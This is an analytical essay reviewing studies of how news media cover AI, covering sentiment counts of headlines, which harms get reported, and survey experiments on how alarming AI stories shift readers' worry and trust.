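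The next step is to write coding rules, which tell people or software how to label each text. Good rules are difficult to write. For example, Sanguinetti and Palomo ask whether the *El País* headline "Artificial intelligence to detect breast cancer in the poorest women" conveys a positive or a negative emotion, and a reader could reasonably say either.

To check the rules, several people label the same texts separately and compare the results. For *Covering AI in Danish business* (2026), the journalists Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg first graded the tone of ten articles on a five-point scale, from strongly negative to strongly positive. All three agreed in only 25% of cases. Agreement improved when they cut the grades to positive, neutral and negative. But they ran the second test on the same ten articles, which they had just discussed, so it probably overstates how well they agreed on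 the rest.

Some agreement happens by luck, especially when there are only three labels. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of reliability, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha measures how well coders agree, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If coders disagree on 10% of articles and would disagree on 50% by guessing, alpha is 0.8. When software does the coding, researchers usually compare its labels with human labels for a small sample of articles.

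### Counts that found fear

Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, a study of nearly 70,000 headlines, that news coverage spreads a disproportionate fear of AI. Their 2024 preprint, *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?*, reports that about 40% of the 67,091 headlines they kept, from November 2020 to February 2024, were negative. About 11% of a smaller sample were fear-inducing.

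The 40% comes from a program called FLAIR, which had no neutral label, so it labeled even a headline that simply announced a new product as positive or negative. It labeled the other 60% positive. Samuel and colleagues also tried three programs that score headlines on a scale. On average, two rated the headlines mildly positive and one very slightly negative.

The 11% figure is more informative because it comes from people reading the headlines. They marked 1,284 of 12,000 randomly chosen headlines (10.7%) as fear-inducing. Their definition was broad, covering anything that evoked "fear, worry, anxiety, or concern". It included a headline about OpenAI's aim to use Microsoft's money to build AI as smart as humans, which some readers would find exciting. The preprint also lists "AI ethics", "AI safety" and "responsible AI" among phrases that promote fear, although companies use all three in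 their own publicity.

The sample, however, probably lowered the figure. It came from Google News, where the largest source was AI Times, a South Korean site. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, was also among the largest, and the sample included posts from the company blogs of Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies rarely describe their own products as frightening, so the share in ordinary newspapers could well be above 11%.

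Samuel and colleagues also trained software to recognise fear in headlines, but its errors could make fear seem more common in the news than it is. In a test where half the headlines were fear-inducing, one version correctly flagged 324 of 385 frightening headlines (84%) and wrongly flagged 70 of 386 others (18%). Real news has a much higher proportion of harmless headlines. If the program made errors at the same rates on the 12,000 headlines that people had read, it would flag about 1,080 of the frightening ones and 1,940 of the rest. That would put the share of fear-inducing headlines at 25%, when the human coders had found 10.7%.

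Samuel and colleagues answer the objection that 11% is not much by comparing it to a pinch of cyanide in a large bowl of rice. They may be right that a few frightening headlines have a large effect on readers, but counting headlines cannot test that.

Sanguinetti and Palomo compared AI headlines from the six months before ChatGPT's launch with those from the six months after, using one national and one regional newspaper from each of five countries. The number of AI headlines rose from 273 to 1,409. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones in both periods, but positive sentiment fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%.

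They thought sentiment was a poor guide to alarm, so they also built an "AI anxiety" index from nine features of a headline. The score rises if AI is the subject of the sentence, or is described as doing something human or posing a threat. It also rises if the headline is phrased as a question, refers to the future, contains pronouns or names no particular person or place. A cheerful headline such as "Will AI plan your next holiday?" would score on several of these, so the index partly measures clickbait.

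After ChatGPT's launch, the index rose by 11% overall, falling by 7% in the national newspapers but rising by 61% in the regional ones. Much of the regional rise came from a change in which newspapers supplied the headlines. Sanguinetti and Palomo give separate figures for four of the five regional papers, and all four rose by less than the group as a whole, by between 16% and 59%. *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the calmest headlines of all ten papers, supplied 79 of roughly 100 regional headlines before ChatGPT but, judging by the published growth rates, only about a third afterwards. The regional average would therefore have risen even if no newspaper had changed its style.

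Still, anxiety did rise at some papers. Sanguinetti and Palomo note that it tended to rise most at those that had written little about AI and suddenly wrote a lot. They suggest that these papers lacked the experience and resources for balanced coverage. This fits the idea that newsrooms without specialists are more likely to publish alarming coverage, though the evidence comes from ten newspapers.

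### Counts that found optimism

*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. It classes 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative, which leaves about 77% neutral. Headlines that took a strong position mostly presented AI as an opportunity. Two of the five main themes were stocks and market forecasts, so much of the sample seems to have been investor news.

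Technology publications have also been favourable on the whole. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) used one program to score 22,230 full articles published between 2006 and July 2024 by ten outlets, including *Wired*, CNET and The Verge. The tone was generally positive throughout, but since 2022 articles have contained more positive and more negative content and less neutral content, which suggests that writing about AI has become more emotional. Because the same program scored every year, this is better evidence of change than a comparison between studies.

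Vestergaard and colleagues read 498 Danish articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies, mostly from print editions. They judged the tone of each article by its headline and subheading, and found 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. The focus on companies makes the result more positive, since a story about a company that has adopted AI is likely to mention what the company hopes to gain.

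About a fifth of the negative articles were about companies that used little or no AI. The coders marked 78% of the stories in this category as negative. One of the report's examples of a negative headline says that missed gains from robots are costly for the construction industry. The concern in such stories is that there is too little AI, so taking the 21% as a measure of fear of AI would overestimate it.

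Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded 208 whole articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Of these articles, 46% mainly stressed benefits and 37% mainly stressed costs. The coders agreed well, with alpha generally above 0.80.

The three newspapers differed a great deal:

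| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |

Benefits lead overall largely because the *Journal* published the most articles. If each newspaper counted equally, the result would be nearly tied, at 42% for benefits and 40% for costs.

The articles mostly mentioned mundane drawbacks. More than half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, and about a quarter mentioned bias or inequality. Only five of the 208 mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. Vicsek and colleagues found more disappointment with AI than hype about it. Terms such as "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and journalists who used them tended to be dismissive. This supports Shakeel Hashim's complaint that reporters did not take the possibility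 of very powerful AI seriously, at least for that year.

The study also bears on Nielsen's complaint that the industry leads the coverage. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product under discussion, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers as having a stake if they were developing the system themselves. The sources may not have caused the tone, since a reporter who sets out to write about a successful product will naturally call its maker. Even among articles that quoted only interested parties, 38% in the *New York Times* stressed costs, compared with 7% in the *Journal*.

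In the Reuters Institute's 2018 study of UK coverage, which Nielsen cites, 33% of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 American articles. No one seems to have made a comparable count of sources for coverage since ChatGPT's release, so the strongest evidence for Nielsen's view predates it.

### One hundred headlines, four results

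The result of a count can depend heavily on which publications and rules the researcher chooses. Suppose a researcher collects 100 headlines about AI, 40 from national newspapers and 60 from trade and finance sites.

| Kind of headline | Example | National newspapers | Trade and finance sites | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | AI tool spots cancers earlier | 8 | 27 | 35 |
| Announcement | Company releases new chatbot | 8 | 22 | 30 |
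| Open question | Are schools ready for AI? | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Immediate harm | Cloned voice cheats pensioner | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Extinction | AI could end humanity, scientist warns | 4 | 0 | 4 |

One coding rule labels benefits as positive, immediate harms and extinction as negative, and everything else as neutral. Another has only positive and negative labels, as FLAIR does, so it must count announcements as positive and open questions as negative.

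| Rule | All 100 headlines | The 40 from national newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 35% positive, 15% negative | 20% positive, 30% negative |
| Two labels | 65% positive, 35% negative | 40% positive, 60% negative |

Without making any arithmetic or coding mistakes, the researcher could use the full set and three labels to report that good news about AI is more than twice as common as bad news, or use the newspapers and two labels to report that most AI news is negative.

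Findings about the tone of AI coverage vary with the outlets sampled and the program used to measure it. Vestergaard and colleagues applied the same rules to every article and found that 34% were negative in Denmark's national media, 11% in its trade press and none in local papers. Samuel and colleagues ran several programs on one set of headlines, and some put the average tone above neutral while others put it below.

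The gap between Samuel and colleagues' 40% and the 5% in *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* therefore does not show that AI news became more cheerful between 2023 and 2025. It may have, since the spring 2023 headlines about extinction fall only within the earlier period, but finding out would require scoring both sets of coverage by the same rules.

These counts also give every article the same weight. Sanguinetti and Palomo report that the *Guardian*'s website gets about ten times as many monthly visits as *La Voz de Galicia*'s, but a headline in either paper counts once. A front-page warning also counts the same as a brief item in the business pages. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's claim that doom dominates the coverage could therefore still be true of the stories that most people notice, even if those stories are a small part of what newsrooms publish. None of the counts covers her other point,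 that reporters seldom say who funds the people giving the warnings.

### Whether AI news is gloomier than other news

To judge whether newsrooms treat AI as especially frightening, a researcher needs to compare AI coverage with coverage of other topics. If a third of AI stories are negative, for example, that might simply be because a third of all stories are.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman used two language models to compare the tone of 8,924 articles about AI with that of 4,000 articles mainly about something else. The articles were in English and were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East.

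In North America, 33% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of other articles in the same publications. In the other regions, 13 to 15% of AI articles were negative, compared with 15 to 25% of other articles. North American publications were therefore more negative about AI than those elsewhere, but less negative about AI than about other news.

The models also wrote a one-sentence moral for each story and chose keywords for it. Cautionary keywords, such as "risk" or "skepticism", were 15 percentage points more common in North American stories than in those from the other regions. When Piper and Pearman compared only stories of similar tone, the gap shrank to 5 points, and it remained whichever newspaper they left out. Most of the extra caution therefore goes along with a general habit of negative reporting, but a little seems to be specific to AI.

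The 4,000 other articles may not represent the news as a whole, because they all turned up in the search for AI and so either mentioned it in passing or matched by accident. English-language outlets in China or the Middle East may also differ from what most people there read. Even so, the comparison is the best available test of whether the press singles out AI, and it counts against a simple version of the claim that it does. Americans who read mostly bad news about AI are probably reading even more bad news about other things.

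In North American coverage of AI, tone also varied by subject. Stories connected with politics were the most negative, and those about media, entertainment and law leaned negative too. Stories about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were more positive. Someone who follows political news may therefore get a much darker picture of AI than someone who reads the business pages of the same newspaper.

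### Which dangers get attention

Allaham and colleagues studied which AI harms the news reports. They used a language model to list every harm mentioned in 31,252 articles from January 2022 to October 2024, and about 40% of the articles mentioned at least one. The model then sorted the harms into seven categories from a risk list compiled at MIT, and its choices matched human coding well.

The table gives the share of each country's articles that mention a harm of each kind. An article can count in several rows.

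| Kind of harm | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental | 37% | 37% | 35% | 29% | 25% | 45% |
| Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation | 31% | 38% | 39% | 35% | 35% | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | 21% | 21% | 16% | 26% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 20% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 15% | 19% |

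In the United States and South Africa, the most common worries were economic, social and environmental. In Australia, India, Israel and the UK, deliberate misuse was the most common worry, though only by a small margin in the UK. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's history of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why discrimination gets more attention in South Africa and Israel, but they did not test this. They warn that they lack the local expertise to interpret such differences, and they included only English-language news.

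This scheme puts existential risk under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that also includes chatbots making elementary mistakes. About 20% of the American articles mentioned something in that category, but this figure does not show how many discussed extinction.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers, uses categories they drew up themselves and covers 42,853 articles from 27 countries over the same period. Existential risks came fifth of six, behind societal, legal, content-related and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. The two studies collected their articles in much the same way, so they are not independent, but both suggest that most reporting on AI's dangers concerns immediate harms. These totals give little support to critics such as Natasha Lennard, who fear that talk of apocalypse draws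 attention away from present harms, though the data end well before the debate she was writing about.

Concern about losing control of AI is also much older than ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises a study in which Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found that this concern had grown, along with hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare.

### Left, right and the meaning of bias

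Allaham and colleagues also sorted the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Only about 460 of the 7,893 articles came from right-wing outlets, so the percentages for that group are less certain than the others.

Right-wing outlets mentioned economic, social and environmental harms least often, in 26% of their articles, compared with 37% for left-wing outlets and 40% for outlets just right of centre, the highest share. Right-wing outlets were more likely than left-wing ones to mention deliberate misuse (43% against 36%) and discrimination (36% against 25%).

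Right-wing outlets covered discrimination by AI more than left-wing outlets did, but the two sides described different victims. Right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that chatbots favoured left-wing views. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on a woman who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her after a facial recognition system picked her out. Counting only the category would miss this difference and suggest that the right cared more about discrimination by AI.

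Left-wing and right-wing outlets also differed on what makes AI unsafe. Articles on the left tended to concern systems that did not work well enough, such as chatbots with flimsy safeguards. Those on the right more often concerned systems that might become too capable and cause extinction or a loss of human control. Allaham and colleagues illustrate this difference with quotations but do not count the articles on each side, so it is more a hypothesis for further research than a finding. If the difference is real, Americans who read only right-wing outlets may have encountered the idea of existential risk more often by late 2024 than those who read only left-wing ones.

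### None of the studies checked the facts

Tone, topic and accuracy are separate properties of a story. In the invented example, every percentage in the tables would stay the same even if ten of the 35 headlines about benefits repeated false claims by companies and all four headlines about extinction quoted scientists correctly.

None of these content analyses compared the articles' claims with independent evidence. The checks they report tested only whether the articles had been coded accurately. Allaham and colleagues, for example, read 50 articles and found that their software had summarised the harms properly in 48.

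Samuel and colleagues came closest to raising the question. They wanted to separate justified warnings from hyped ones but left this for future research. They still called the level of negativity "unreasonable", which they could not know without first separating the two. Much of their case rests on an argument from first principles that AI is no more dangerous in itself than a mathematics textbook and that only human misuse makes it harmful.

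Sanguinetti and Palomo make a similar assumption. Their index is meant to capture distorted portrayals of AI, and they give as an example the historian Yuval Noah Harari's statement that AI is an alien intelligence that might destroy civilisation. They hold that AI is a human product without a will of its own, and that treating it as autonomous is a misconception. Researchers who expect AI systems to pursue their own goals would dispute that. If researchers assume that talk of AI escaping control is mistaken, they will count every such headline as a distortion, even when the reporting is careful.

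Vestergaard and colleagues found that Danish articles often described what companies planned to do with AI, while only about 12% dealt mainly with efficiency or financial results. They recommend that reporters follow up and ask what the technology achieved. An outside researcher could also take a sample of old articles and check the companies' promises and the predicted harms against what happened. This would be slow and would not work for warnings about extinction.

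### The missing count of autumn 2026

These studies all cover news published before extinction became a mainstream story. On 9 September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers had given numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had triggered the panic and returned the subject to the headlines with a warning in his resignation post. Two weeks later, Linehan (2026) argued in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a media column in the *Irish Times*, that coverage of the debate left readers without enough answers.

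Nobody appears to have published a content analysis of that autumn's coverage. Academic studies are slow. *The Many Morals of AI* came out in October 2026, but the newest articles it analyzed were two years old. The Danish journalists were much quicker, reporting in spring 2026 on articles from all of 2025. A similar team could count the autumn's stories within a few months. It would need to score some earlier coverage by the same rules and give extinction its own category.

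Such a count would almost certainly find more stories about extinction than any study so far. That alone would not show that newsrooms had become more alarmist, because there was also more alarm among researchers to report. Comparing outlets in the same weeks would be more useful, because it could show whether they gave the probabilities and conditions that scientists attached to their warnings, and whether they quoted anyone who disagreed.

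## Experiments that show people alarming AI news once

A survey experiment can show whether news stories change what readers believe, which counting the stories can't. Researchers divide people into groups at random, show each group different material and then ask everyone the same questions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that only 12.4% used survey experiments, while nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys.

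Most of these experiments suggest that reading something frightening about AI makes people a little more worried straight afterwards. Nobody seems to have checked whether the worry lasts. The largest experiment found no consistent sign that talk of extinction makes people care less about immediate harms.

### What random assignment adds

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard talk in March 2026 based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the book and gave the talk. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because people chose from seven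 ranges of probability and 61% chose the same range both times.

The talk probably changed some minds, but nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour with a sceptic, or after thinking about the question again. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. They were also an unusual group, since 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of US voters.

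When chance decides who reads a frightening story, the groups differ at the start only by luck, so any later difference too large to be luck must come from the story. Random assignment removes the selection effect that makes it hard to compare the audiences of different news sources.

Participants in these experiments may not be typical of the public, and they may guess what the researchers expect. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* is a 2026 experiment on a related subject, in which people read positive or negative news articles about robots that work alongside humans. They rated the two kinds of article differently on every quality except how interesting they were. Readers evidently notice a slant, and some may adjust their later answers to match it.

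Reading one assigned story also differs from following the news. Participants have to read a story they might have scrolled past, usually with no competing story beside it and nobody to discuss it with. They have also already seen years of AI news, so the experiment measures the effect of one more story, not the effect of all the coverage so far.

### Five headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody was in more than one experiment.

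One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with the opening lines of its article. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning that they recorded them in advance. Researchers usually take a result seriously if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large when the headlines have no effect, is below 0.05. If all 69 hypotheses were false, three or four would still be expected to pass that test by luck. Hoes and Gilardi therefore also report adjusted p-values, which set a stricter standard.

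The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
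| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The best-supported result is that people came to see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up by a point and nobody else changing. But the "capability" question had people rate how likely it was that AI would cause "or be capable of causing" the problem. This mixes two ideas, since someone can believe that AI could end humanity and still think it very unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first study and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Their main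 text doesn't estimate how much the headlines changed the perceived likelihood of catastrophe.

The results for immediate harms are mixed. In February, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms by nearly two-thirds as much as their ratings of its capability to cause catastrophe. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance after adjustment. In June, the same measure rose slightly. The simple average of the May and June results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale.

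In the June study, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and rated immediate harms as more likely, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of immediate harms and catastrophe about equally. That is strange if they had human extinction in mind, and suggests that people don't take such scales very literally.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

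Many critics, including Natasha Lennard, say that warnings of apocalypse draw attention away from harms AI already causes. Hanna and Bender made this argument in Scientific American in 2023. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three co-authors suggest this happens because people and institutions have limited attention, so a new priority takes some of it from the others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) summarises a related argument by the philosopher David Thorstad, that technology companies can use talk of existential risk to appear responsible and escape pressure over the harms they cause now.

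Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the simplest version of this objection, that people who start to worry about extinction stop worrying about bias or fraud. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of discussing present ones.

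Her caution is justified, partly because the estimates are imprecise. The June figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which rules out a large distraction effect but not a small one.

The questions also let people avoid a trade-off, since they could give both kinds of risk the top score. Some of the studies did ask people to rank risks, and offered them a petition for responsible AI development to sign, but the published article concentrates on the ratings. The control group read nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may take the place of one about a biased hiring system. Readers might then forget about the bias without deciding that it mattered less.

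Surveys of individuals are even less informative about institutions. A government might fund research on AI takeover with money it would otherwise have spent fighting fraud, even if every voter remained worried about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions the experiments leave open.

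### When people have to choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made people choose between dangers. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and their paper openly aims to get the public to demand AI regulation. They believe that existential risk is real but that talking about it is a poor way to win support.

An October 2025 experiment tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling from each. Participants found messages about jobs and children the most compelling and those about existential risk the least. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked only fourth.

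This is the opposite of what the distraction objection would suggest. But the test measured which messages people preferred, not whether any message changed their opinions, and it had no control group. A message that ranks last can still frighten people. Each theme also had only three messages, and one about an AI therapist did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been neutral.

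Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond less to dangers outside their own experience. They did not compare these explanations with simpler ones, such as people doubting that the threat is real.

### From one sentence to a whole article

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) reported an early experiment on AI framing, which they ran in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 1,936 Americans. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group also read a "social progress" sentence saying AI could improve lives and solve many problems. A second group instead read a "Pandora's box" sentence saying AI brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a control group read neither.

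Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one and 2.50 in the control group. Bingaman and colleagues put the difference between the hopeful and frightening groups at 0.17 standard deviations. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control.

They also showed some people pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or menacing film machines, including a Terminator. The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they did when combined with the sentences. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film machines and read the frightening sentence, and highest (2.70) among those who saw Alexa and Siri and read the hopeful one. These are the two extremes of 16 small groups, so luck probably widened the gap. The gap is still weak evidence that science fiction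 could strengthen the effect of alarming news.

An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used mock news articles of just over 400 words and found much larger effects. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans and gave each a positive article, a negative article or only a short definition of AI. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, so the experiment mainly tested alarm about everyday harms. The negative one warned, for example, that students might never learn to write properly.

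People then rated AI's likely effect on those areas and on quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). Compared with the definition alone, the negative article lowered the average by 0.80 and the positive one raised it by 0.40. The negative article also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67, reduced trust in science and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. The positive article raised support for development by 0.24 and had no clear effect on views of science or regulation. (The researchers print exactly the same pair of figures, −0.67 and +0.24, for a question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.)

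The researchers may have distorted these results by removing anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, since the control group had no article to skim. The remaining article readers may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, which would make the groups less comparable despite random assignment.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta also found a large effect in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025). They gave 2,142 Americans short texts about AI and the environment and asked them to rate AI's future environmental effect from −100 (bad) to +100 (good). A text about AI's energy use lowered the average rating by 29 points, and one about energy savings raised it by 21. The negative text also lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity by about 11 points, although it didn't discuss humanity's future. The positive text had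 no such wider effect.

In this experiment, some people read that the information came from a scientist, and others that it came from a news outlet. The source made almost no difference. The negative text lowered views of AI's environmental effect by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a news outlet. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that people resist alarm when it comes from journalists. People who read any of the texts also rated themselves about 4 to 5 points out of 100 less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did. They may have discovered that the subject was more complicated than they had thought.

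In both experiments, the largest effects were on questions close to what people had just read. Someone who learns that AI uses a lot of electricity and then rates its environmental effect less favorably may be better informed, so the change alone doesn't show whether the text misled anyone.

### Frightening content and human-sounding language

Critics also object to language that makes AI sound like a person, as when a reporter writes that a model "thinks" or "decides". Such language raised a headline's score on Sanguinetti and Palomo's index of AI anxiety. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on readers in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans seven or eight pages of excerpts from news articles, press releases and white papers, in versions with or without such language. Before and after the reading,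 they asked about loss of human control, job replacement, responsibility for harm, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

The human-sounding language had little or no immediate effect. A separate group of 97 people read excerpts that warned of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views changed substantially, and they began to use more human-sounding language about AI. Readers seem to respond much more to what a story claims than to human-sounding language, at least within a single session. If so, a count that treats human-sounding headlines as alarming may include headlines that don't alarm readers.

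Hou and colleagues analysed only the 815 of 900 responses that had at least seven of nine comprehension questions correct. Many people read news less carefully than that, so the warnings might affect ordinary readers less.

### Trust in AI after an article or a chat

Fear could also affect whether people trust AI systems. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress and the other risk. The article also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither.

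The main result was that trust in AI was 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale after the progress version than after the alarming one. That figure applies only to articles that called the chatbot neither empathetic nor precise. In the same statistical model, the difference was 0.03 when the article called the chatbot empathetic and −0.05 when it called it precise, so the average across the three is about 0.14. No group read an article without a slant, so the experiment can't separate the effect of alarm from the effect of optimism.

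In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that emphasised either progress or risk, then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. The article's slant had no clear direct effect on trust in the chatbot (0.11 points). It had a very small indirect effect, because the progress version made people less afraid and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more. Using a chatbot may affect trust more than what people have read about AI. But the two experiments also used different articles, and in the second, the article was not about the chatbot people judged.

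Both experiments had trouble with careless answers. Silva Luna and colleagues originally planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. That would have removed about three-quarters of the participants, so they relaxed the rule before analysing the data. If many people were clicking without reading, the effect on attentive readers may be larger than the experiments measured.

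*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports by far the largest figures, from an experiment with 1,491 members of a representative US panel. Participants who read short texts about AI advances trusted those advances less than other participants trusted scientific advances that didn't involve AI. The difference was 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating.

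These figures don't measure the effect of alarm, because neither group read deliberately frightening news. In the dating comparison, one group read about romantic relationships with chatbots and the other read about the brain chemistry of love. Unsurprisingly, people trusted the brain chemistry more. The result shows that some AI stories make people uneasy even when the reporter isn't trying to alarm them.

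### The effects on one scale

The other experiments use scales of different lengths, so the simplest way to compare their results is to divide each change by the length of its scale. For example, a change of 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 10% of the four-point range. Few researchers published enough detail to convert their results into standard deviations, but the model-fit figures from Silva Luna and colleagues allow a rough conversion.

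Every change in the table is towards a darker view of AI.

| Experiment | Comparison | What people rated | Share of scale | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, 1–5 scale | Extinction headlines or none | Capability to cause catastrophe | 6–7% | |
| Hoes and Gilardi, 1–10 scale | Extinction headlines or none | Capability to cause catastrophe | 3% | |
| Bingaman and colleagues | Frightening sentence or none | Support for AI | 2%, not significant | 0.10 |
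| *Science Communication*, 2025 | Negative article or none | Effect on jobs, health care and other areas | 13% | |
| *Science Communication*, 2025 | Negative article or none | Support for development | 11% | |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Negative text or none | Effect on the environment | 15% | |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Negative text or none | Effect on humanity | 5% | |
| Silva Luna and colleagues, chatbot not described | Risk or progress article | Trust in AI | 7% | 0.32 |
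| Silva Luna and colleagues, average of three versions | Risk or progress article | Trust in AI | 2% | 0.10 |

Texts about electricity, jobs and schools had larger effects than headlines about extinction, but they were also longer, and the questions matched them more closely. Nobody has compared an article about extinction with an equally long one about immediate harms, using the same questions for both.

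### Rival messages and fading effects

People often read alarming and reassuring stories in the same week. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, people who read both the alarming and the reassuring sentence gave an average of 2.55, between the averages for the two sentences alone and close to the control group's 2.50. This is consistent with the messages cancelling out, but the differences were too small to be sure. At the Harvard event, Kestin put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience's estimates still rose on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. There was no comparison group, so it is impossible to say how much more the audience would have moved if Soares had spoken unopposed.

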